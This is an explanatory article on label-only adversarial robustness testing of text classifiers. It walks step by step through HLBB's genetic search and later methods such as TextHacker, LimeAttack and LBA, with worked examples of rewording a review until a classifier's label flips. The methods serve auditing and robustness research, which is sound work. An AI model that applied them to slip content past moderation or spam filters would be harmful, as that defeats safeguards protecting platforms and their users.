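# Label-only adversarial robustness testing of deployed text classifiers for audits

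## What a label-only robustness test is

A label-only robustness test checks whether a text classifier, a program that assigns texts to categories, returns the same category when somebody rewords a text without changing its meaning. For example, a social network's moderation service might label each comment "allowed" or "removed". A tester submits an insulting comment and gets "removed", then replaces one word with a synonym and gets "removed" again. After a few dozen swaps, one version comes back "allowed", although any reader would find it as insulting as the original. The tester has found an error by seeing only the label for each submission, without knowing how the service works inside.

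These tests come from computer security research, so the literature calls the search procedure an attack and the person running it an attacker. Auditors and developers can use the same procedure. *Label Forensics* (2025), a paper on interpreting the labels of an unknown classifier, gives the same label-only access to an "investigator".

A classifier is a function F: X → Y, where X is the set of all texts and Y is a finite set of labels. For the moderation service, Y has two members. The tester starts from a text x that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an altered text x′ with F(x′) ≠ F(x). The altered text must also stay close to the original in meaning. Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, writes this condition as Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is the lowest score that the tester accepts. *PivotAttack* (2026) adds a query budget B, the maximum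 number of submissions the tester may make for one text.

### What the tester can see

Researchers sort attacks by how much of the classifier the attacker can observe. With access to the model's internals ("white-box"), a tester can compute gradients, which measure how strongly each small change in the input would push the classifier towards an error. With score access ("soft-label" or "score-based"), the tester submits texts and sees the classifier's confidence in each label. With label-only access ("hard-label" or "decision-based"), the tester sees only the predicted label.

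A tester learns much less from deleting a word when the classifier returns only a label, without a confidence score. Suppose the tester deletes an insult from the comment and the confidence in "removed" falls from 0.97 to 0.71. The tester now knows that the word influences the classifier and is a good candidate for replacement. If the classifier returns only the label, the result is "removed" both before and after the deletion, and the tester has learned almost nothing. *LimeAttack*, by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, gives this as the reason that ranking words by importance in the usual way, as many score-based attacks do, fails without scores.

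*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the same difficulty geometrically. A score usually rises and falls smoothly as the input changes, so a search can follow the slope. The label is a step function that is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, where the classifier switches labels. A search therefore gets useful information from the label only near that boundary.

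An attack can need far more queries when it has access only to labels instead of scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked an image classifier at several levels of access. With scores, their attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% and needed a median of 2.7 million. These figures do not carry over to text, because each attack had to produce one particular wrong label, picked at random, whereas most text attacks accept any wrong label, and because an image has far more adjustable parts than a sentence has words. Saxena's label-only attack on text averaged about 110 to 190 queries for one-sentence film reviews and about 1,200 to 1,900 for reviews averaging 215 words.

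Testers work from labels alone mainly because the operator of a service decides what its interface returns. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of Google Photos, which attached labels to users' pictures without any scores. Researchers disagree on how common this is. Zhu and colleagues argue that classifiers reached through a programming interface do not reveal their probabilities, while Saxena notes that in 2020 the language services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft did return scores, but moderation on social media platforms did not. Both can be right about different outsiders. A developer who buys a classification service may well get scores, while someone whose comment is removed from a platform sees only that it is gone. A tester who has no agreement with the platform is in the same position as that commenter.

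Label-only methods are also useful when more access is available. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) observe that a developer can block a gradient-based attack by making the gradients useless, and a score-based attack by adding randomness to the model, without making the classifier more robust. They argue that an attack that uses only the final decision could get past such defences. It also works on classifiers without gradients, such as the decision-tree models that Cheng and colleagues attacked.

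Definitions of label-only access vary slightly. Ilyas and colleagues count a ranked list of several labels as label-only access, which gives the tester more information than the single top label meant here. A tester can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting texts on the real service, but adversarial examples do not always carry over from one model to another.

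### Label flips, adversarial examples and the rates

A label flip is any change in the predicted label after the text is altered. An adversarial example is narrower because the altered text must keep the original's meaning and correct label, and the classifier must label it wrongly. Papers often use "adversarial" for both. In a footnote, Brendel and colleagues warn that "adversarial" in their algorithm means only that the input meets the attack's criterion, such as a changed prediction, and does not imply a wrong decision.

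*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) includes a label flip that is not an adversarial example in the sense used here. The paper's classifiers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the premise that a man in jean shorts is grilling, one classifier correctly labelled "The man is walking his dog" a contradiction. The paper's search method then produced "A man is winning a race", and the label changed to neutral. The new sentence does not qualify, whatever its correct label may be, because it makes a different claim from the old one.

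The rates that papers report are easiest to follow with an invented example. A tester collects 100 comments, and the moderation service labels 90 of them correctly. The tester runs the attack on those 90, and it flips the label of 72 while staying within its constraints. Human readers judge that 60 of the 72 altered comments still deserve their original label. In one of these, the attack replaced two of the comment's 20 words.

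| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Label flips | count of changed labels within the constraints | 72 |
| Adversarial examples | label flips that keep the original's meaning and correct label | 60 |
| Attack success rate | label flips ÷ texts classified correctly at first (72 ÷ 90) | 80% |
| After-attack accuracy | texts still classified correctly ÷ all texts (18 ÷ 100) | 18% |
| Perturbation rate of the 20-word comment | words changed ÷ words in the text (2 ÷ 20) | 10% |

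The success rate includes 12 flips that the human readers rejected. Only 60 of the 90 comments, or 67%, led to a confirmed error.

Papers do not all calculate "attack success rate" the same way. Saxena defines it as the accuracy before the attack minus the accuracy after it, which would give 72% on the invented numbers here (90 minus 18). But his tables report the drop as a share of the original accuracy, so a fall from 78% to 18.9% appears as a success rate of 75.8%. Zhu and colleagues divide by all texts in the test set, and their formula, read literally, also counts texts that the classifier got wrong before anyone altered them, which gives 82% on the invented numbers. The gaps are small when the classifier starts out accurate and grow as its original accuracy falls.

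An attack's measured success also depends on how many words it is allowed to change. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, discard altered texts in which more than 25% of the words were changed, while Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10%. An attack that often needs to change 15% of the words would look much stronger under the first rule than under the second.

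Maheshwary and colleagues attacked a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, that sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.0% to 1.1% by changing an average of 3.13% of the words, about seven in a review of average length.

A search involves thousands of candidate texts, too many for a person to read, so attacks estimate similarity in meaning automatically. A sentence encoder is a language model that turns a text into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, calculated as u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

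### Ordinary accuracy, random noise and search

Accuracy on a test set is an average over texts that people happened to write. An adversarial test searches for a failure close to a given text, and a classifier with high average accuracy can still do badly on it. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compared two filters trained on the same email. With both set to block 10% of legitimate messages, a maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than a naive Bayes filter. But it also gave some individual words very large weights. Adding the word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate email produced 63% of the score change needed to get a typical blocked spam message through, compared with 13% for the naive Bayes filter's strongest word. The more accurate filter therefore looked easier to fool, if a spammer could find those words.

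Finding effective word changes takes search. Lowd and Meek calculated that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained random words. When they let a simulated spammer send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them, 30 well-chosen words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. Adding words to spam is less constrained than replacing words with synonyms, but search also outperforms random choice in synonym attacks. On the IMDB reviews, Maheshwary and colleagues began by swapping in random synonyms, which changed 20.1% of the words on average. Their full search reduced this to 3.1%.

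Much of the gap comes from the number of possible versions of a sentence. If ten words each have 50 possible synonyms, the sentence has 51¹⁰ versions, or more than 10¹⁷. A test with random substitutions samples a few of them and estimates how often the classifier fails under accidental variation. That estimate is useful for a service that regularly receives typing errors and odd phrasing, but it gives little assurance against an attacker who needs only one failing version and uses each answer to choose the next attempt.

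### Where label-only text attacks came from

The idea dates back to at least 2005, earlier than the current literature tends to suggest. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes an attacker who sends instances to a classifier, learns only whether it flags them as malicious, and wants the smallest change that escapes detection. For linear filters that register which words are present, the paper proves that the attacker can escape detection with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proofs do not extend to neural networks.

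Label-only work on neural networks began with images. In December 2017 Brendel and colleagues published the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already gets the wrong label, however distorted, and takes small random steps towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Ilyas and colleagues followed in April 2018. In July 2018 Cheng and colleagues searched for the direction in which the decision boundary lay nearest to the original image, using binary search to measure the distance in each direction they tried. These methods rely on changing an image by arbitrarily small amounts. They could not work on text unchanged, because text has no point halfway between "cheap" and "miserly".

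Saxena posted TextDecepter in August 2020. If replacing a word with a synonym does not change the label of a whole review, that label cannot show whether the replacement brought the attack closer to success. TextDecepter therefore also submits the sentence containing the synonym, alone or joined with others, and treats a changed label there as progress. The attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews to 30.9% with this step, but only to 63.2% without it. Using only the labels from Google's commercial language service, it cut the service's accuracy on short film reviews from 76.4% to 16.6%.

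In December 2020 Maheshwary and colleagues posted a genetic search attack that later papers generally call HLBB, though *LBA* (2026) calls it HLA. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to explore the label-only setting in language processing. TextDecepter had already been public for four months and had made much the same claim. The HLBB paper's survey of related work also lists the 2017 attack by Zhao and colleagues as an earlier one that needs only the predicted label. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) still names HLBB as the first label-only attack on text.

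## Genetic search using only the predicted label

HLBB is a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates, which here are altered versions of one text. In each round it scores every candidate with a fitness function, picks high-scoring candidates as parents, combines the parents into new candidates (crossover) and makes small changes to the results (mutation). The method suits text because it works directly on discrete choices such as words and needs no gradients. But it needs a fitness function that separates better candidates from worse ones, and earlier genetic attacks on text used the classifier's confidence for this.

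### What earlier genetic attacks relied on

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked a sentiment classifier with a population of 60 altered versions of a film review. Each candidate began as the original review with one word replaced. To replace a word, the attack took its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, used a language model to keep the four that best fitted the surrounding words, and inserted the one that most raised the classifier's probability for the wrong label. That probability was also the candidate's fitness, so texts that brought the classifier closer to an error were more likely to become parents. The search ended when a candidate received the wrong label, or after 20 rounds if none did.

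This attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search that made the same kind of replacement without a population succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. The software library described in *TextAttack* (2020) includes the genetic attack with the same population size, number of rounds and 20% limit on changed words.

With label-only access, this fitness function cannot rank candidates because they all receive the original label. The search can only pick parents at random until a candidate happens to change the label.

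Adding other measures of fitness does not solve this. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (Mathai, Khare and colleagues, 2020) rates each candidate on the change in the classifier's probabilities, its word overlap with the original and its similarity in meaning. A tester can calculate the overlap and similarity without the classifier, but the unchanged original text scores best on both.

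Researchers still develop score-based genetic attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) uses the gap between the classifier's "positive" and "negative" scores as fitness and searches for texts that close it. In the attack's most successful case, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 5.8%. The paper describes the classifier as a black box, even though the attack reads its scores. An auditor who has only labels therefore cannot assume that an attack described as "black-box" will work.

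### Starting from a text that already flips the label

HLBB, the method of Maheshwary and colleagues, searches in the opposite direction, first making a heavily altered text that already gets a different label and then working back towards the original while keeping the label flipped. Brendel and colleagues had done the same with images.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) suggest in *TextHacker* that labels are more useful when the tester edits a text that already flips the label. Replacing a word in such a text often changes the label back, and the tester then knows that the word matters.

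HLBB's objective is a constrained maximisation:

maximise S(x, x′) subject to C(F(x′)) = 1

F, x and x′ are defined as before, S is the semantic similarity score, and C is 1 if x′ flips the label and 0 otherwise. The paper also writes the objective as S(x, x′) + δ, where δ is 0 if x′ flips the label and −∞ otherwise. A text that does not flip the label therefore ranks below every text that does, however similar it is to the original.

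The fitness function can now separate good candidates from slightly better ones, because it no longer comes from the classifier. The tester calculates S with the Universal Sentence Encoder, without querying the classifier. The classifier's label only determines which candidates may stay in the population.

### How the search proceeds

The attack first lists up to 50 synonyms for each word, except very common words such as "the". It finds them using word vectors that researchers have adjusted so that a word's nearest neighbours are synonyms, and removes those with a different part of speech. It then picks 30% of the words in the text at random and replaces them one by one, each with a random synonym, submitting the text after every replacement until the label flips. If the label is still the same after all these replacements, the search has no starting text and the attack fails.

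The starting text usually contains more changes than are needed to flip the label, so the attack next restores original words. It tests each restoration separately by submitting the resulting text, and discards those that undo the flip. It ranks the rest by how similar the resulting text is to the original. Then it restores the words cumulatively in that order, stopping just before the flip would be undone.

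Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *HQA-Attack* that HLBB calculates this order only once, although every restored word changes the similarities that determine it. Their attack recalculates the similarities after each restoration.

The genetic stage works on the words that are still different from the original. Its main operation is mutation, which handles one position at a time:

1. Put the original word back. If the label stays flipped, keep the original word and stop.
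2. Otherwise, try every synonym on the list for that position.
3. Discard the synonyms that lose the flip or make the text less similar to the original than it was before.
4. Keep the synonym that gives the highest similarity.

One mutation can take up to 51 submissions, and later papers criticise HLBB for the number of queries it needs.

The attack builds its first population by mutating the restored text once at each changed position, which gives one candidate per position. In every round it sets aside the candidate most similar to the original, so that the best text so far cannot get lost. It then draws two parents. The probability of drawing candidate y is

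exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_k)

where z_y is the similarity of candidate y to the original and the sum runs over the whole population. This favours better candidates only mildly. A candidate with a similarity of 0.90 is about 10% more likely to become a parent than one with 0.80, and even a score of 1 beats a score of 0 by a factor of only e, or about 2.7.

Crossover creates a child by randomly taking the word at each position from one of two parents. The attack repeats this with the same parents until it has one child fewer than the population size. It discards children that no longer change the predicted label and have a lower similarity than the text it set aside. The paper's wording is ambiguous about whether a child must fail one or both of these tests to be discarded, but a child that doesn't change the label cannot satisfy the objective. The attack then mutates each remaining child at one random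 position, unless that position already holds its original word. These children and the text set aside form the next population.

Maheshwary and colleagues set the population size to 30 and allow at most 100 rounds. They allow at most 25 mutations at any one position to keep the search from settling on a local optimum, which is a text that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

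### A worked example

An invented 15-word review reads, "The dull plot and clumsy acting make this long film a tedious evening for anyone." The classifier correctly labels it negative. A limit of 30 per cent allows four replacements, and the random draw picks the positions of "film", "dull", "clumsy" and "tedious". The table tracks these four positions; its labels and similarity scores are also invented. A dash in place of a score means that the text does not flip the label, so the search does not need the score.

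| Step | "dull" | "clumsy" | "film" | "tedious" | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | dull | clumsy | film | tedious | negative | 1.00 |
| Replace "film" | dull | clumsy | footage | tedious | negative | – |
| Replace "dull" | muted | clumsy | footage | tedious | negative | – |
| Replace "clumsy" | muted | ungainly | footage | tedious | negative | – |
| Replace "tedious" | muted | ungainly | footage | laborious | positive | 0.62 |
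| Restore only "film" | muted | ungainly | film | laborious | positive | 0.74 |
| Restore only "dull" | dull | ungainly | footage | laborious | positive | 0.69 |
| Restore only "clumsy" | muted | clumsy | footage | laborious | negative | – |
| Restore only "tedious" | muted | ungainly | footage | tedious | negative | – |
| Restore "film" and "dull" | dull | ungainly | film | laborious | negative | – |
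| Mutate at "dull" | drab | ungainly | film | laborious | positive | 0.80 |
| Mutate at "clumsy" | muted | awkward | film | laborious | positive | 0.83 |
| Mutate at "tedious" | muted | ungainly | film | wearisome | positive | 0.79 |
| Crossover | muted | awkward | film | wearisome | positive | 0.87 |
| Mutate the child at "dull" | dull | awkward | film | wearisome | positive | 0.93 |

The label flips at the fourth replacement. Restoring either "film" or "dull" alone preserves the flip. The attack restores "film" first because that gives the higher similarity. Restoring "dull" as well would turn the label back to negative, so the attack leaves "dull" replaced and continues with three changed words.

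Mutating each of the three positions gives a first population of three texts. The table shows only the best synonym that the mutation found for each position. The attack sets aside the text with "awkward", which has the highest similarity, 0.83. The three texts have nearly equal probabilities of becoming a parent (33.1%, 34.1% and 32.8%).

Suppose the attack picks the texts with "awkward" and "wearisome". They differ at two positions, which allows four combinations. One contains both of the better synonyms, keeps the flipped label and raises the similarity to 0.87. The attack then mutates this child at the position of "dull". It tries the original word first, and this time the label stays positive.

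The round ends with "The dull plot and awkward acting make this long film a wearisome evening for anyone." Two of the 15 words differ from the original, a perturbation rate of 13.3%, and the review is still plainly negative. Restoring "dull" failed when the text contained "ungainly" but worked after "awkward" replaced it. The restoration stage could not have found this version because it never swaps one synonym for another.

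### Results

In their May 2021 paper in the AAAI conference proceedings, Maheshwary and colleagues test HLBB on 1,000 texts from each dataset. Most of the datasets contain reviews, news or questions. SNLI and MultiNLI contain sentence pairs, and the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

The table gives the results for BERT. For comparison it includes TextFooler, a score-based attack that ranks words by their effect on the classifier's confidence and replaces them in that order until the label changes.

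| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | After HLBB | Words changed by HLBB | After TextFooler | Words changed by TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 7.4% | 10.7% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 96.5% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
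| Yahoo Answers (question topics) | 150 | 79.1% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 17.7% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 8 | 89.1% | 5.2% | 16.7% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 10 | 85.1% | 5.2% | 13.5% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

The perturbation rates depend heavily on text length. In a 20-word review, 10.7% is about two words, and SNLI sentences are so short that replacing one word changes about an eighth of the sentence.

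HLBB beats TextFooler almost everywhere despite having less information, partly because TextFooler stops at the first flip, whereas HLBB can continue for up to 100 rounds, removing or improving changes. This does not show that labels are as useful as scores, because the comparison does not give both attacks the same number of submissions.

The comparison with the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues is weaker. For a recurrent network on IMDB, the HLBB paper lists a success rate of 97.0% with 14.7% of words changed for the older attack, and 99.8% with 2.9% for HLBB. Alzantot and colleagues reported the same figures for their attack in their own paper, but they limited the reviews to 100 words and attacked a network of a different design. These differences may explain some of the large gap in changed words.

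The paper's success rates also need a small correction. Most of them equal 100% minus the accuracy after the attack, so they count the classifier's original errors as successes, as Zhu and colleagues' formula does. Maheshwary and colleagues claim success rates above 90% on both kinds of task, but for BERT on Yahoo Answers, the accuracies in the table give a success rate of 89.9% on the texts the classifier originally got right.

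The altered texts did not always fool other classifiers. On IMDB, the texts that HLBB found against BERT lowered a convolutional network's accuracy only from 89.2% to 85.0%, but on SNLI they lowered the accuracy of another model, InferSent, from 84.0% to 38.5%. A tester assessing a particular service therefore has to run the search on that service, or at least check the texts there.

### What each stage contributes

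Maheshwary and colleagues also ran an ablation study on BERT, removing stages of the attack. The table gives the share of words changed and the average similarity to the original.

| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement only | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| Random replacement and restoration | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
| Random replacement and genetic search | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
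| All three stages | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

Most of the reduction in changed words comes from restoring the original words. On IMDB, restoration alone lowers the share of changed words to 6.0%. Without restoration, the genetic search can do nearly as well, partly because its mutations also try the original words, but it runs at least five times more slowly and, according to the paper, usually gets stuck in a local optimum.

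The synonym lists matter too. When Maheshwary and colleagues let the first stage insert random words from the whole vocabulary, the later stages did not fully correct for it. The final texts on MR differed from the originals in 18.0% of their words instead of 10.7%, and their average similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.53.

The random start also largely determines whether the attack succeeds, since the later stages only improve a text whose predicted label has already changed. Liu and colleagues compared HLBB with three other label-only attacks that used the same random start, and they report a single after-attack accuracy for all four. The later stages can affect the success rate if the tester limits how many words may change. HLBB's first stage may replace 30% of the words, which exceeds the paper's 25% limit for final texts, so some label changes count as successes only because the later stages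 restore enough of the original words.

Flipping the label early is an advantage when queries are limited. Yu and colleagues allowed several attacks 2,000 queries per IMDB review. With a population of 30, HLBB succeeded on 77.0% of the reviews and Alzantot and colleagues' score-based attack on 35.5%. The score-based attack used so many queries per round that it often ran out before its first flip, while HLBB could stop at any point after its first stage and still have a result. With a population of four, the score-based attack rose to 88.2% and HLBB fell to 65.3%, but the score-based attack changed 9.4% of the words and HLBB 4.5%. Access to scores still helped if the tester chose settings that suited the query limit.

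### What the paper leaves out

HLBB has no minimum similarity like Saxena's ε. It searches for the most similar text but accepts any result that flips the label and stays within the limit on changed words. The low accuracy after the attack does not measure how similar the texts are to the originals. On SNLI, the average similarity after all three stages is only 0.45, so many of these texts would fail even a lenient threshold.

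One of the paper's examples shows the risk that replacing a word can change the correct label. Given the premise that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, BERT correctly judged that "If we travel for 90 minutes, we could arrive at larger ski resorts" follows from it. HLBB replaced "ski" with "skating", and the label changed from entailment to neutral. The new label is arguably right, because a premise about ski resorts does not establish anything about skating resorts. Other examples are more convincing, such as BERT changing its label from positive to negative when "Highly watchable stuff" became "Exceedingly watchable stuff". Maheshwary and colleagues asked human readers to check a sample of the altered texts, but the search itself cannot distinguish a classifier error from a justified label change.

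The paper also reports no query counts. It gives the maximum number of rounds, but the number of submissions a typical text required also depends on how many words remain changed and how often a mutation has to go through the whole synonym list. Later tests with up to 1,000 submissions per IMDB review gave different results. Liu and colleagues report that HLBB changed 5.6% of the words in its attack on BERT, while *LBA* reports 18.8%. The two papers used different samples, and *LBA* counts the submissions of the first stage towards the limit, which may account for part of the difference. Both figures are well above the original 3.1%, which suggests that the original experiment used more submissions.

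The classifiers in the 2020 experiments are now mainly of historical interest. BERT's fall to 7.4% on short film reviews is a result for one fine-tuned model, and an auditor cannot apply that figure to a service that runs on a current large language model. Later work still uses HLBB's search design. Yu and colleagues kept its random start followed by optimisation, and *LBA*, published in July 2026, uses HLBB's random start for every label-only attack it compares. *LBA* also includes the full HLBB attack as a baseline on smaller models, but omits it from the tests on large language models because of its weaker results.

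## Later search methods that use only the label

HLBB uses the yes-or-no answer from each submission once, to keep or discard a candidate. Later attacks combine many answers into an estimate that guides the next change. Some estimate a direction in which to move each word, and others estimate how much each position in the text matters.

### Directions in word-vector space

Replacing a word with a synonym can be represented as a difference vector, which is the synonym's word vector minus the original word's. This vector is short when the two words have similar meanings. *TextHoaxer*, by Ye, Miao and colleagues, collects these vectors in a perturbation matrix P with one row per word. The row for an unchanged word is zero.

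TextHoaxer begins with HLBB's random start but keeps only one altered text, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random direction U and form a nearby matrix V = P + βU, where β sets the size of the step.
2. Rebuild a text from the original. Start with the words that have the largest rows in V, replace each with the synonym nearest to the point that V indicates, and stop when the label flips.
3. Compare the similarity scores of the rebuilt text and the current text. If the rebuilt text is closer to the original, move P towards U. If it is further away, move P in the opposite direction.
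4. Reduce the size of the rows, with a penalty on changed words that matter little.

For word i, the third step adds η(s_new − s_old)u_i / β to row i of P. Here s_new and s_old are the two similarity scores, u_i is the random direction for that word and η is a step size. The classifier's labels only determine when the second step stops replacing words. The direction of the update comes from the similarity scores, which require no queries.

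In a test on short film reviews with a tight query budget, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words when attacking BERT, and HLBB changed 14.5%. Both attacks began from the same random start and left the classifier with 1.0% accuracy.

Ye, Chen and colleagues, in *LeapAttack*, object that a random direction may not point towards any available synonym. Their attack tries real synonyms instead and estimates the direction from the labels. It first restores original words, as HLBB does. Then, for each word that is still changed, it submits k versions of the text with different synonyms in that position. A version scores μ = +1 if the label stays flipped and −1 if it does not. The estimated direction is

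g = Σ (μ_l − μ̄) d_l / (k − 1)

where d_l is the difference vector from the current word to synonym l and μ̄ is the average score. The attack picks the synonym that lies most nearly in direction g.

If three of four synonyms keep the flip, the average score is 0.5, so each success gets a weight of 0.5 and the failure gets −1.5. The estimate points away from the failed synonym and, less strongly, towards the other three. If all four had kept the flip, every weight would be zero and the estimate would give no direction. The attack restores words first because a single synonym is more likely to change the label close to the decision boundary.

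### Word-by-word refinement

HQA-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, also begins by restoring original words. It then orders the remaining changed positions and improves them one at a time. At each position, it estimates a promising direction and represents it with a single "transition" synonym. According to *LBA*, this avoids submitting the whole synonym list. If it gets stuck, HQA-Attack returns to an earlier altered text.

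Each label shows only whether the flip survives one replacement while all the other words stay the same, and the result can change once other words are replaced. In the invented film review, the search could restore "dull" only after "awkward" had replaced "ungainly". An attack that chooses the word in the position of "dull" first may keep an unnecessary change unless it returns to that position later.

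### Word importance from past flips

Yu and colleagues keep a record of what happened after each replacement. Their attack, TextHacker, has a table with a weight for every available word at every position, including the original word. All weights start at zero. In each local search the attack picks a few changed words, replaces each with either the original word or another synonym, and submits the result. It accepts the new text if the label stays flipped, and updates the table in either case:

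| Result of the replacement | Weight of the new word | Weight of the old word | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label stays flipped | +r | −2r | −r |
| Flip is lost | −r | +2r | +r |

The position's total falls after a success, because the flip evidently does not depend much on the word that was there, and rises after a failure. The attack alters unimportant positions more often by picking position i with a probability proportional to 1 − σ(W_i), where W_i is the position's total and σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). With r = 1, a position with a total of −1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with a total of +1.

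The σ function keeps large totals from dominating the choice. Yu and colleagues found this necessary because their updates are coarse. When the attack replaces three words at once, all three share the credit or blame for a single label, even if only one word affected it.

TextHacker still keeps a population of texts and mixes pairs of them as HLBB does, but it uses the weights to decide which parent supplies each word. Its fitness function is 1 minus the perturbation rate for texts that flip the label and 0 for the rest, so label-flipping texts with fewer changed words score higher, whether or not those words fit the original meaning. With 2,000 queries per text, its success rate against BERT was 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points higher than HLBB's across all five classification datasets.

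### Word importance from a local surrogate

LimeAttack, by Zhu and colleagues, does without an altered starting text. It borrows LIME, a method for explaining a single decision of an unknown classifier with a surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates the classifier on texts close to the one in question. The attack makes variants of the original text by masking random words, submits them, and fits the linear model

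label ≈ θ₀ + Σ θ_i z_i

where z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked. Variants closer to the original count for more in the fit. A large θ_i means that the original label depends heavily on word i.

Masking several words at once is more likely to change the label than deleting one. But if every masked text still gets the original label, the fitted weights are all zero and the words cannot be ranked.

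LimeAttack then replaces words with synonyms in order of importance, using beam search to keep ten partly altered texts at each step. It picks about a third of them from the candidates most similar to the original, a third from the least similar and the rest at random, because a text's similarity score does not reliably indicate how close it is to flipping the label.

The text has one masked variant per word, so for a 20-word review the ranking takes about 20 of the 100 queries that the paper allows. A 150-word text would use up all 100 before the attack had tried a synonym, so a tester with long texts would have to fit the surrogate on fewer variants.

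### LBA: sampling from likely adversarial examples

*LBA* criticizes greedy search, which makes the best available change at each step. Once a greedy attack has chosen a word for a position, it may never try combinations that require a different word there. LBA draws on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for exploring a large set of possibilities that is designed to visit better ones more often. The method makes a random change, always accepts it if it scores well enough against the current state, and otherwise accepts it with some probability. It can therefore pass through worse texts on the way to better ones.

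LBA starts with HLBB's random replacement and restores some of the original words. The positions that are still different form a fixed list. Each round then has four steps:

1. Pick a random position from the list and replace its word with a random synonym.
2. Calculate an acceptance ratio α for the new text, without querying the classifier.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and β. If it is below α, accept the text and submit it. Otherwise keep the current text and spend no query.
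4. If the submitted text flips the label, add this to the position's flip count and try to restore more original words.

An accepted text becomes the current text whatever its label, according to the paper's description, while the attack separately remembers the best adversarial text it has found. With u as the current text and v as the candidate, the acceptance ratio is

α = min(1, [π(v) g(u|v)] / [π(u) g(v|u)])

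The target function π is the product of position importance A and text quality Q:

A(v) = exp(f_j) / Σ exp(f_t)

Q(v) = 0.25S + 0.50C + 0.15G + 0.10P

In the first formula, f_j is the flip count of the position just changed, and the sum runs over all positions. In the second, S is the semantic similarity score and C measures how far the perturbation rate has fallen since the start. G is 1 if the candidate has no more grammatical errors than the current text and 0 otherwise. P is based on perplexity, a language model's measure of how unexpected a text is. The g terms are the probabilities of moving between the two texts. LBA derives them from similarity, and their ratio, g(u|v)/g(v|u), equals exp(S(u) − S(v)).

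To illustrate one decision with the film review, suppose the starting text had three changed words and the current text has two: "The dull plot and awkward acting make this long film a wearisome evening for anyone." The last change was at the position of "clumsy". LBA now proposes replacing "wearisome" with "tiresome". The flip counts are 1 for the position of "dull", 3 for "clumsy", 2 for "tedious" and 0 elsewhere. The paper gives no formula for C, so this example sets C to the share of the initial changes that the search has undone.

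| Quantity | Current text ("wearisome") | Candidate ("tiresome") |
|---|---|---|
| Flip count of the position last changed | 3 | 2 |
| Position importance A | 0.476 | 0.175 |
| Similarity S | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reduction in changed words C | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Grammar G | 1 | 1 |
| Perplexity term P | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quality Q | 0.599 | 0.604 |
| Target π = A × Q | 0.285 | 0.106 |

The ratio of the targets is 0.371. Multiplying it by exp(0.93 − 0.95), or 0.980, gives α = 0.36. The paper does not state β either. With β = 1, LBA accepts "tiresome" and submits the text if the random draw is 0.25, but rejects the word without a query if the draw is 0.60. If the submitted text flips the label, the count for the position of "tedious" rises to 3.

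Flip counts affect this decision far more than quality does. A difference of one flip changes the ratio by a factor of e (about 2.7), while the difference in quality changes it by less than 1%. If a position falls five flips behind the one last changed, its candidates have an acceptance ratio of about 0.7%. The list of positions never shrinks, but the search can end up rarely changing some of them because others happened to gain flips early. The paper also calls f a frequency. If f were a share between 0 and 1 instead of a count, position importance could change the ratio by at most a factor of e.

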